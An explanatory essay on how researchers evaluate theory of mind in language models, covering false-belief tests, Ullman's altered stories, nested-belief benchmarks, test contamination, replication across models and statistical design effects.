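Evaluators can either read a model's word probabilities or mark the answer it writes. These measures are not independent, because the model selects its words from those probabilities. If the prompt is the same and the answer is a single token, the most probable option will usually be the written answer too. Reading the probabilities resembles tracking an infant's gaze in that neither requires a spoken answer, but gaze might be independent of what a child says.

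They can still disagree when the prompt or the form of the answer changes. Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities of the listed answers, while Gu and colleagues marked what the models wrote, and they got very different results for the same models:

| Model and study | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, written answers | 88.1% | 38.5% | 54.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, probabilities | 99.4% | 28.9% | 26.2% |
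| Qwen-2.5-7B, written answers | 76.4% | 25.3% | 23.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, probabilities | 83.4% | 50.7% | 74.0% |

The two studies may have differed in other ways, so the scoring method may not be the whole cause. Still, they lead to opposite conclusions about whether Qwen usually recognizes that Mary acted reasonably.

The remaining contrast is between answering with and without written reasoning. This resembles the contrast between the slow and fast systems in Apperly and Butterfill's account of children, but a model uses the same network to write its reasoning and its answer. Written reasoning also does not reliably help. It made the best models nearly perfect in Ackerman's game, but *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally did no better on theory-of-mind tests than similar models not trained to reason. Limiting the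 length of the reasoning models' reasoning improved their scores.

The studies in this section combine the four contrasts differently:

| Test | What the prompt asks about | Name or use | What researchers score | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM, mental state | What Mary knows | Name | Written answer | In some models |
| SimpleToM, behaviour | What Mary will do | Use | Written answer | In some models |
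| Saxena and colleagues, behaviour | What Mary will do | Use | Word probabilities | Not in the main test |
| Riemer and colleagues, play | The model's own move | Use | Moves | Not in the main test |
| Slater and colleagues, acting | How to produce a stated belief | Use | Actions | Allowed |

If a gap appears in one test but not in another, a difference in any of these columns could be the reason. To learn which one matters, an evaluator has to change one column at a time.

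### What an evaluator can infer from a gap

Suppose a shopping assistant has read that a batch of chips is mouldy and sees that Mary has just ordered some. Nobody will ask it whether she knows about the mould, so it has to infer that she probably doesn't and warn her. The most relevant test therefore gives the model a task, doesn't mention the belief, and provides the same tools and the same opportunity to reason in writing as the model will have in use.

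Questions about beliefs are a poor substitute for unprompted tasks. In Slater and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to achieve the goals in 69% of the tasks whose questions it had answered wrongly, but also in 48% of those whose questions it had answered correctly. For GPT-5, the figures were 27% and 18%, so its answers were even less useful for predicting which tasks it would fail. None of these studies followed models in real use. It is reasonable to expect that unprompted tasks predict behaviour there better than questions do, but confirming this still requires comparing test scores with the mistakes that assistants make with real users.

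Averaging the measures hides differences that matter to an evaluator. Saxena and colleagues report similar overall SimpleToM scores for Llama-3.1-8B (51.5%) and GPT-oss-20B (57.6%). But GPT-oss was right about behaviour 69.6% of the time, compared with 28.9% for Llama, and right about judgement only 3.1% of the time, compared with 26.2%. GPT-oss would be a much better choice than Llama for predicting what customers will do, but a very poor choice for deciding whether they were at fault.

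An average score can also rise while one of the abilities it measures gets worse. When Saxena and colleagues added a worked example to Llama's prompt, the model's overall score rose to 59.8% and its behaviour score to 66.0%, but its judgement score fell to 14.0%.

A reminder sometimes closes most of the gap, so a gap doesn't show that a model is unable to use what it can report. The better score may come from a habit such as always answering "no", so a gap also doesn't show that the model has an understanding it fails to use. The lower score may also reflect a difficulty unrelated to belief. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) found that much of the difference between models and people on such tests came from turning the story into a reliable sequence of events, and that reasoning about beliefs accounted for much less of it than the overall scores had suggested. Difficulty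 with the sequence of events is less likely to explain failures on two-sentence stories about mouldy chips than failures in a house full of agents.

Similar scores for acting and answering also don't show that both rely on one ability, because a model can fail different tasks in each version. GPT-5 scored nearly the same on both, but it failed 62 tasks only when acting, 74 only when answering, and 28 in both versions. If its failures in the two versions were unrelated, we would expect it to fail about 21 tasks in both.

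## What is the simplest explanation of a language model's success?

Psychologists asked whether infants pass false-belief tests by representing beliefs or by doing something simpler, and AI researchers asked the same question about language models in 2023. That February, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) tested several models on 40 false-belief tasks. Models published before 2020 solved almost none of them. A January 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 70%, about as many as six-year-olds, and GPT-3.5, from November 2022, solved about 90%.

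Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, suggested that language models' ability to track false beliefs had emerged as a by-product of learning language. Text is full of people with mistaken beliefs, so a program that keeps track of those beliefs should be better at predicting the next word. The simpler explanation was that the models had learned how false-belief stories usually end.

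### Eight versions of each story

Every story in that first test involved a false belief, so a model could have passed by always naming an object's first location or the words on a label. After feedback from reviewers, Kosinski rewrote the stories and added true-belief controls. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), published in a journal in 2024, describes the revised test.

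Half of the 40 tasks use a misleading container and half use a moved object. In one of the moved-object tasks, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. The model has to complete two sentences: "The cat jumps out of the" and "John will look for the cat in the". In three true-belief versions, John watches Mark move the cat, Mark phones John to tell him about the move, or Mark plays with the cat and puts it back in the basket. Kosinski then swapped the basket and the box in all four versions to make eight scenarios, and a model passed the task only if it got all eight right.

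GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks, including 90% of those with a container and 60% of those with a moved object. Rewriting the stories lowered GPT-3.5's score from 90% to 60%, and adding the controls lowered it to 20%. So most of its original success was poor evidence that it could follow what the characters believed.

It is very hard to pass all eight scenarios by guessing. A respondent who flips a coin between two answers gets one scenario right half the time, two a quarter of the time, and all eight once in 256 tries:

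(1/2)⁸ = 1/256 ≈ 0.4%

A model that follows beliefs and gets each scenario right 95% of the time would pass about 66% of the tasks, or 170 times as many as the coin-flipper. (Models also had to complete the sentence about where the cat really is, but that doesn't require any understanding of belief.)

Kosinski's strict scoring also makes the comparison with six-year-olds unreliable. He took the children's scores from Wellman and colleagues' meta-analysis, in which children did not have to pass seven other versions of each story. Six-year-olds often fail true-belief controls, so they might do much worse than GPT-4 under his rules.

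Guessing is also not the only simple way to pass. These are the answers that respondents with various fixed habits would give about where John will look:

| Respondent | Cat moved while John is away | John watches the move | Mark phones John about the move | Mark puts the cat back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows John's belief | Basket | Box | Box | Basket |
| Always names the first location | Basket | Basket (wrong) | Basket (wrong) | Basket |
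| Always names the present location | Box (wrong) | Box | Box | Basket |
| Assumes that anyone who was absent is wrong | Basket | Box | Basket (wrong) | Box (wrong) |
| Expects people to search where they last saw the object | Basket | Box | Basket (wrong) | Basket |
| Names the first location unless the story says that John saw or heard about the move | Basket | Box | Box | Basket |

The version with the phone call detects three of the habits, including the rule that people look for something where they last saw it, which Perner and Ruffman proposed that infants use. The version in which Mark puts the cat back detects only the assumption that absent people are wrong. The swapped scenarios detect a preference for the word "box".

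I will call the habit in the bottom row the default rule. None of the eight scenarios detects it, because the story always states explicitly when John has learned about the move. To detect it, an evaluator needs a story in which John can find out where the cat is, but the reader has to infer that he can.

### A see-through bag

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, had already written stories like this in response to Kosinski's first version. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), he took two of the original stories and changed each in four ways that should remove the false belief. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Ullman made the bag transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn. But when GPT-3.5 completed a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag, it gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%.

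Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, expanded Ullman's examples into a larger test, with up to four altered versions of each of Kosinski's stories. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to hints from its owner.) GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original moved-object stories, but 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object was *on* the containers instead of *in* them. It scored 83.3% when somebody told the character about the move. This is roughly what the default rule predicts.

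An older version of GPT-3 scored 66.7% on stories with transparent containers, but it probably did not understand them better. These stories are true-belief controls, so a model that tends to name the object's real location will get them right. An evaluator should therefore require the model to pass the false-belief stories as well.

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on seven of Ullman's eight alterations and gave them to four models that reason in writing: Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini. They used only two stories of each kind, and their scores include half marks for answers that were partly right or that a model later corrected.

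| What Ullman changed | GPT-3.5's probability for the wrong answer (2023) | Average score of four reasoning models (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 94% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 81% |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag | 97% | 94% |
| Sam filled and labelled the bag herself | 87% | 88% |
| The two containers are transparent | 94% | 13% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 0% |
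| Mark tells John that he will move the cat | 97% | 100% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | Not tested |

The reasoning models handled most of the stories about labels but failed when a character only had to look around the room. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. Adu should see the flower when he comes back. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" in its reasoning and concluded that he would look on the chest.

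De Haan and colleagues don't think Claude was only matching a familiar pattern. They suggest that the change is trivial only to someone who can picture the room. Both explanations could be right, since a model that struggles to work out what Adu can see may fall back on the usual ending. Models newer than GPT-5 may do better.

### Are the altered stories fair?

Kosinski objected that Ullman had used only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few failures don't show how often a model fails. He also argued that a model might fail a story about a transparent container because it doesn't understand transparency, in which case the failure would be weak evidence about its theory of mind.

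Ullman argued that some failures should count for more than an average score. If a machine answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 correctly but cannot do 213 × 261, it has probably not learned to multiply, even though it scored above 99%. Shapira and colleagues' results also answer the first objection, because GPT-4 failed every story of two particular kinds. The objection about transparency is harder to answer.

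Ullman himself later accepted, in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), that altered stories add task demands, because the reader has to know what transparency implies and combine this with the rest of the story. The wording can also mislead. People usually mention things because they matter, so a reader told that Sam reads the label on a transparent bag has reason to think the label is important. A child who watches puppets act out the scene gets no such hint. Ullman's story with transparent containers also keeps the sentence "He doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away", which might suggest that John is still mistaken. Four-year-olds who fail true-belief controls may be responding to a similar hint.

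In 2024, James Strachan and his co-workers compared models with people on a range of established tests, and GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. Hu and colleagues report that when the team gave people altered stories like Ullman's, people's scores fell too, although the models did significantly worse. An evaluator should therefore compare a model's drop with the drop in people who read the same text. If people fall from 95% to 85% and a model falls from 95% to 40%, whatever makes the altered stories harder for people might explain about 10 points of the model's 55-point drop.

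The other 45 points could still come from trouble with transparency. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) tested this by spelling out inferences that the altered stories leave to the reader. According to Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, many of the errors disappeared when the story stated what transparency implies, which suggests that the models mainly had trouble with the physical scene. But once a story says that Sam sees the popcorn, a model that follows the default rule, giving the usual answer unless the text says otherwise, will also get it right. This control therefore can't distinguish that model from one that tracks beliefs but knows little about glass.

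A better control would ask about the same scene without asking about a belief, as Zaitchik's photograph task did for the Sally-Anne test. Suppose a camera by the door photographs the room as John walks in. The model has to say which glass container holds the cat in the photograph. If it answers correctly but predicts that John will look in the other container, it is misjudging what John sees or believes. If it gets the photograph wrong as well, it has probably misunderstood the scene.

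The evaluator also needs a story in which the containers are glass but John is still at school when somebody phones to ask him where the cat is. John hasn't seen the room since he left, so he should name the first location. A model that has learned to change its answer whenever a container is transparent would fail.

### How many events does a hard question depend on?

Evaluators have also tried to make tests harder by nesting beliefs, as in "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" This is a fourth-order question because it names four layers of belief. But if all four people watched the cake's last move together, the answer is the cake's actual location.

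You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, measure how many layers a question really needs. They break it into shorter questions by adding one person at a time:

1. Where does Amy think the cake is?
2. Where does Amy think Ben thinks it is?
3. Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks it is?
4. Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks it is?

For each question, they find the latest event that settles the answer. The number of *different* events is the question's effective order. If *s*₁ is the event that settles the first question, *s*₂ the event that settles the second, and so on, then:

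effective order = number of distinct events in {*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₖ} ≤ *k*

Here *k* is the number of people in the question. Suppose Amy and Ben together see somebody put a cake in the fridge. Ben leaves, and Amy sees the cake moved to a cupboard. Amy now thinks the cake is in the cupboard, but she thinks Ben thinks it is in the fridge, because he saw only the first event. The two beliefs depend on different events, so the question of what Amy thinks Ben thinks has an effective order of two. If Ben had stayed, both beliefs would have depended on the move to the cupboard, and the effective order would have been one.

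You and colleagues checked the deepest questions in three existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions:

| Benchmark | Layers of belief in its deepest questions | Questions that need a separate event for every layer |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 2.5% |

The figure for Hi-ToM is 3 questions out of 120. Another 89 depend on only one or two events. In 85% of the 120, the correct answer matches the object's real location or the answer to one of the shorter questions, so a model could ignore some of the people and still be right.

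These shortcuts affect earlier claims of success. Hu and colleagues describe a study by Winnie Street and her co-workers in which models reached human level on nested questions and GPT-4 outperformed people on the deepest ones. You and colleagues checked that test too, using a language model to mark the relevant events, and found that none of the statements in the test's three deepest levels needed a separate event for every layer.

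For their own benchmark, they planned who would see and know what before anyone wrote the stories, so that every layer of the main questions would depend on a different event. There are 1,000 of these questions, divided equally among five depths, and the models have to write an answer instead of choosing from a list:

| Respondent | First-order questions | Fourth-order questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 32.5% |
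| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 14.5% |
| Average of the four models | 73.5% | 20.0% |
| People | 58.3% | 6.7% |

The models answered without extended written reasoning. With it, their average on the fourth-order questions rose from 20.0% to 60.5%, so the lower score is not the limit of what they can do.

People scored even lower than the models, but the comparison is unfair because the 20 participants read only three of the stories and could not look back at them while answering. Some of their errors were probably failures of memory. Nobody would conclude from a score of 6.7% that these adults did not understand belief, and we shouldn't conclude that about a model from a low score at this depth.

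People also seem to have benefited from shortcuts. They scored 41.7% on fourth-order control questions, which were designed to allow simpler routes to the answer.

You and colleagues found more direct evidence of shortcuts in two models whose internal workings they could examine, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. On the main questions with two or more layers, both models scored 10% when no shortcut gave the right answer. When one did, Gemma scored 64% and Qwen 56%. On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were correct answers to a shorter version of the question.

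To find out where these wrong answers came from, the researchers hid one paragraph of the story at a time from the part of the model that was producing the answer, and measured how much less probable the model's original answer became. In 81% of cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen, the probability fell most when they hid the paragraph that settled the shorter question. This is good evidence that the models were using information about the wrong layer of belief, and developmental psychologists can't get this kind of evidence from a child.

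Even these questions may allow shortcuts. The events that determine the deeper layers come earlier in the story, so a model that names an early location is more likely to be right about the deepest layer. You and colleagues think this might explain why GPT-6 Sol did slightly better on fifth-order questions (36.0%) than on fourth-order ones.

The answer format can also affect scores. When the researchers offered seven possible answers, Claude Opus 5.5's score on the main questions in the prose stories rose from 35.2% to 89.2%, while GPT-6 Sol's barely changed. The options may have helped Claude eliminate wrong answers, or having to write an answer from scratch may have hidden some of its ability.

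### Has the model already seen the test?

A model may also pass because of contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in its training data. Kosinski tried to prevent this by having a research assistant, who did not know his hypothesis, write new stories. But the training data still contained many similar stories. Kosinski argues that a memorised ending would not fit the controls and the swapped versions. This is a good reply to the idea that GPT-4 had memorised the Sally-Anne test, but it doesn't rule out a more general learned pattern such as the default rule.

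Strachan and his co-workers used previously published tests, so contamination is a bigger worry for their results. Keller and Eisenmann contrast these results with those of Zhuang Chen and co-workers, who wrote new questions and found that GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people. Contamination could explain the difference, but so could the choice of questions.

Shapira and colleagues found that models tended to do best on the oldest tests. The models may have had more chances to train on those tests, or researchers may have made newer tests harder because models had improved. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without access to the training data. Test material does sometimes end up in training data. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included material from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests.

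Publishing a failure creates another problem, because the developer can then train the model on the examples it got wrong. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" a test. They compare it to a calculator that only looks up answers in a table. Each time somebody finds a multiplication it can't do, the developer adds the answer to the table, so the calculator makes fewer mistakes but still only looks up answers.

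New questions protect a test only temporarily, because a company can train its model on whatever evaluators type into it. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing models that anyone can download, because a downloaded copy doesn't change. Ullman worried about this problem from the start, so he chose not to publish a system for generating altered stories. He still apologised in a footnote for probably making future researchers' work harder.

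De Haan and colleagues' results give some reason to think that training on published tests does not fully explain recent progress. Ullman published all his alterations in the same paper, so if developers had simply trained on them, we would expect models to improve on both the transparent containers and the transparent bag. On the eight stories about labels, Claude scored 100% when it wrote out its reasoning but only 69% when it did not, although memorised answers should have helped in both cases. Neither observation is strong evidence, because there were so few stories.

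### The same answers or the same method?

Hu and colleagues think much of this dispute comes from disagreement over whether having a theory of mind means giving the same answers as people or reaching those answers by the same computation. Studies that find a theory of mind in models mostly rely on matching answers, while Ullman's altered stories are meant to reveal a difference in computation. GPT-4 could match people's answers to Kosinski's stories while using a different computation, so the two sides' results don't contradict each other.

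A test can also be valid for people and not for machines. Psychologists put a red dot on an animal's forehead to see whether it recognises itself in a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this wouldn't show that it recognises itself or that the test is useless for animals. Kosinski argued early on that we must either accept that models have a theory of mind or doubt the tests we use on children, but those tests could be valid for children and not for models.

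Hu and colleagues think research should focus on computation. For a capability evaluator, it depends on the decision.

In judging whether a model is dangerous, its behaviour matters most. If a model leaves a customer with a false belief about a contract, the customer is harmed whether the model represented the customer's belief or followed a rule about what people tend to overlook. Evaluators should therefore look for the model's best performance, and they should not be reassured if it fails on a false-belief story about a glass box.

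Behaviour is also enough evidence when a company will use a model for a narrow job and can test it on a fair sample of the situations that job involves. If the model almost always identifies when a customer hasn't heard about a delayed delivery, how it does so matters little as long as the situations stay the same.

A model's method matters when the model will face situations that nobody has tested. An evaluator who knows only that a model scored 95% can't tell whether its next failure will be a random error or part of a pattern, such as failing whenever somebody can see something the text doesn't say they saw. The method also matters when a developer wants to leave out a safeguard because a model failed a test. If the model failed only because it didn't understand that people can see through glass, it might succeed if somebody describes the scene differently.

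None of these decisions requires the model to use the same method as people. That similarity matters mainly to researchers who want to use models to learn about people. You et al. also built a system in which a language model turns the story into a list of who saw or heard what, and an ordinary program looks up the answer. With written reasoning turned on, the system raised the four models' average score on fourth-order questions from 60.5% to 83.2%. People probably don't answer such questions by searching a complete list of events, but an evaluator can inspect the list to see where an error came from. On a sample of 90 questions, the system scored 73.1% with lists written by the models and 100% with correct lists, so its mistakes on that sample came from the models' reading of the story.

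## Would findings about language models hold up if the studies were repeated?

In 2023 Sean Trott and his colleagues gave false-belief stories to a version of GPT-3 and found that it took some account of what the characters knew, though less than people did. OpenAI has since withdrawn that model, so nobody can run the same study again. Other studies could also become impossible to repeat, because much of this research uses a handful of commercial models.

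When someone claims that a finding about models has "replicated", it is worth asking what they repeated.

### The same model, new stories or other models

An evaluator can give the same model the same items again. If the evaluator measures word probabilities, the numbers should be almost identical, but a match shows only that nobody made a mistake the first time. If the model writes its answers, each token is sampled partly at random from the likely ones, so the model may pass a story on one try and fail it on the next.

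An evaluator can also test the same model on new or reworded items to see whether the result depends on particular stories. Testing other models on the original items can show whether the result applies to language models more generally or only to one of them.

A laboratory repeats an infant study by using the same procedure with new children. The closest equivalent for language models is testing other models, because giving one model the same story fifty times is more like testing one infant fifty times.

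*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) counts 2,099 model "participants", which are separate runs of models from four families. For a claim about language models in general, the sample size is therefore closer to four than to 2,099. In one of the study's games, the player is an employee who decides each round whether to work or shirk, while a computer program decides whether to inspect. Gemini 2.0 Flash earned less than people did, with a *p*-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁶⁴. This is overwhelming evidence that new runs of Gemini 2.0 Flash with the same prompt would also earn less, but it is no evidence about the next Gemini model.

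Even for one model, the result depended on the prompt. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points a round, well below people. When Sohail and colleagues asked it to predict the employer's choice before making its own, it averaged 27.8 and no longer differed reliably from people. Each average comes from about fifty runs. Repeating only one of the prompts, however many times, would not have uncovered the other result.

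*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates two sources of random error that affect whether a finding would hold up. Prediction noise is the variation in a model's answers to the same question, and data noise comes from which questions happen to be in the test. Asking every question a thousand times nearly eliminates prediction noise but does not reduce data noise.

### From one model to 41

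*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the GPT-3 study with the original 192 passages on 41 models that anyone can download. The models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families.

In one of the passages, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks, and Marta moves the wine to the fridge. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "David thinks the wine is in the". There are 12 scenarios like this, each in 16 versions. The versions differ in whether David sees the move, whether the last sentence is about what he "thinks" or where he "looks", which place the passage mentions first, and which it mentions last.

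For each passage, they compared the probabilities of the two places:

log odds = log(probability of the garage / probability of the fridge)

A positive number means the model favours the garage. A model counts as sensitive to what David knows if this number is reliably higher when he missed the move. Fourteen of the 41 models (34%) were sensitive after a correction for multiple tests.

Sensitivity is a less demanding standard than accuracy. A model that rates the garage as four times as likely as the fridge when David missed the move, and twice as likely when he watched, is sensitive but gets every true-belief story wrong. The 41 models answered correctly 56.4% of the time on average. The best, a 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, scored 74.5%, though the highest of 41 scores is probably due partly to luck. The 613 human participants, who each read one passage, scored 82.7%.

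Other models showed the same sensitivity as GPT-3, and the best of them did about as well, but only 34% of the 41 models clearly showed it. That figure depends on which models the researchers included, so it shouldn't be generalized to all language models. Larger models did better, by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, and all seven of the larger models in a follow-up test were sensitive. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) reports that Pythia models, which had trained on about a tenth as much text as OLMo 2, performed at chance whatever their size. A sample with fewer Pythia models would probably have had a higher success rate.

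None of the 41 models is a frontier model. Trott and colleagues left out closed models because developers disclose so little about their training and because a closed model can become unavailable. This choice makes the study easy to repeat, but the results don't show what current AI can do. GPT-5, for example, assigned a probability close to 100% to the right container in the simple false-belief story described earlier.

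The researchers also used the models to test how much of people's success could come from patterns in language. If a model's probabilities captured everything people take from a passage, knowing whether David saw the move should not improve predictions of people's answers. It improved them for all 41 models, so the language patterns these models learned can't fully account for how people answer, although those learned by a better model might.

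### "Thinks" and "looks"

Both people and models were more likely to choose the garage when the last sentence said where David *thinks* the wine is than when it said where he *looks*. Trott and colleagues suggest that "thinks" hints that David may be wrong, because somebody who knows that the wine is in the fridge would normally say that David *knows* it is there. The effect in people was near the middle of the range for models, but whether David had seen the move affected people's answers more than it affected any model's.

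Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the same passages to 17 downloadable models. The table shows how often four sizes of OLMo 2 were right at the end of their main training, before they had learned to follow instructions. "Looks" here stands for any wording that describes an action, such as going to get the wine:

| Story and wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
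|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| False belief, "looks" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| True belief, "looks" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |

The 13-billion model got its best false-belief score with "thinks", but with that wording it also named the first location in 81% of the true-belief stories, where that answer is wrong. Its answers depended less on what David knew with "thinks" than with "looks": whether he had seen the move changed how often the model named the first location by only 13 percentage points, compared with 44. An evaluator who used only false-belief stories with "thinks" would miss this and conclude that the model had nearly mastered the test.

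Evaluators can't treat "look" and "think" as interchangeable when testing models, although the two were interchangeable for children in Wellman and colleagues' meta-analysis. Swapping the two words also affected adults who completed the same written passages.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues then tested whether the word itself was responsible. In a version of OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, they calculated a "think vector", the average difference in internal activity between passages with "thinks" and matching passages without it. When they added this vector to the model's activity on passages without the word, the model did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones, as it did when the word was present. They calculated the vector for each scenario from the other 11, so that it would not carry details of the story being tested. This is good causal evidence, but it comes from one model.

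Other claims about models' internal workings also need to be tested on more models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhu and co-workers in which probes could separately detect what a character believed and what was really true. The experiment used two models, each with about 7 billion parameters.

Rivière and her co-authors replicated the effect of "thinks" and, as a check, also asked about Marta, who moved the wine and so always knows where it is. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model leaned more towards the garage for Marta when David had missed the move, and also when the sentence said "thinks". A model that tracked the two characters' beliefs separately would not do this, so OLMo 2's correct answers about David may have come partly from treating the whole story as one about a mistaken belief.

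Three studies have now found the same effect of "thinks", but they aren't independent confirmations. All three used the same 192 passages and tested OLMo 2, and two share authors. Together they show that the effect appears in many models and that different researchers can find it, but not whether it would appear in scenarios beyond the twelve they used.

Some changes of format matter much less. When Trott and colleagues gave 21 instruction-trained models a question to answer instead of a sentence to complete, the average score rose only from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models did not improve. It is hard to predict which changes will matter. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 models on 2,365 school science questions under 32 combinations of wording, answer order and number of worked examples. It measured how reliably one combination shows which questions are hard for a model, and found reliabilities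 from 0.04 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the formula given earlier for unreliable tests, two lists of a model's hard questions would correlate at no more than about 0.65 even if exactly the same questions were hard for the model in both. An evaluator who tests one wording and then explains why a model fails some stories and not others may be explaining a pattern that would change with the wording.

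When a test requires a model to act, further settings can change the result. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found that limits on computer memory affected scores on coding tasks. Some models start by installing a large set of tools, which fails if memory runs out, while others write what they need from scratch. The memory limit therefore affects which model scores higher, although it has nothing to do with coding ability.

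### Being right every time

A single score can also hide how often a model changes its answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a family counted only if a model answered all its variants correctly over repeated tries. Across all 18 models, the gap between the rates of succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

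Some of this drop follows from multiplying probabilities. A model that is right 97% of the time, with mistakes scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time and sixteen in a row about 61% of the time. A second model, whose mistakes all fall on the same few families, can still get about 97% of the families right however often it tries. Both models have the same single-try score, but asking again and taking the most common answer helps only the first.

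The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues built each family around a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a false-belief story given as text doesn't require it. The 85.8% figure therefore can't be applied to social reasoning, but it does show that the best current models sometimes fail questions they are capable of answering. None of the wording studies above tested whether models get the same story right repeatedly, because the studies read probabilities instead of sampling answers.

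Consistent answers are also not necessarily accurate. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared answers to differently worded versions of the same questions about values. People's answers matched about 85% of the time, while those of eight of the nine models matched 100% of the time. A model that called everyone in SimpleToM unaware would also be perfectly consistent.

### A thousand questions from ten stories

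Evaluators often produce a large test by writing a few story templates and changing the names, objects and places. If a model misreads one template, it is likely to misread most of the questions made from it, so each extra question adds little new information. The results are therefore less precise than the number of questions makes them look.

Survey researchers have a formula for this, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, applies to language models. If each template produces *m* questions, and *r* is the correlation between answers from the same template, then:

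design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of unrelated questions that would carry the same information. Suppose 1,000 questions come from ten templates, so *m* is 100, and *r* is 0.1, a fairly weak correlation. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the 1,000 questions carry as much information as about 92 unrelated ones (1,000 / 10.9).

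If a model scores 80% on this test, the usual formula gives a 95% interval from 77.5% to 82.5%. The correction widens it to about 72% to 88%. Another model that scores 75% would look clearly worse under the usual formula, but with the correction, the choice of templates could much more plausibly explain the difference.

Making more questions from the same templates hardly helps:

| Templates | Questions from each | Total questions | Design effect | Equivalent unrelated questions |
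|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10.9 | 92 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100.9 | 99 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.9 | 526 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

With ten templates and a correlation of 0.1 between questions from the same template, the effective sample size in the last column can never exceed 100, even with a million questions. Writing 90 more templates would raise it far more than writing 9,000 more variations of the existing ones.

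*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that account for this grouping, which also occurs when a test asks several questions about one passage or translates a question into many languages. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the exam by Kelly and her co-authors also accounts for grouping, computing its intervals by resampling the 136 families rather than the 544 questions. But the correction needs enough groups, and *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) likewise finds that the standard methods can fail on small tests, even after an adjustment for groups. Ten templates are therefore too few to make the corrected interval very reliable.

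Trott and colleagues found that models from the same family tended to answer alike, so 41 models from five families provide less evidence than 41 unrelated models would.

The design effect applies to an overall score, but the shared template helps when an evaluator compares two versions of the same story. Anything that makes the wine story unusually easy affects both versions and largely cancels out, so the 12 scenarios are better for showing that a model responds to what David saw than for estimating how often it would be right about false beliefs in general.

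### What would sceptics and proponents have to agree on?

A version of ManyBabies 2 for language models might bring Kosinski and Ullman together to settle their disagreements about method before testing any models.

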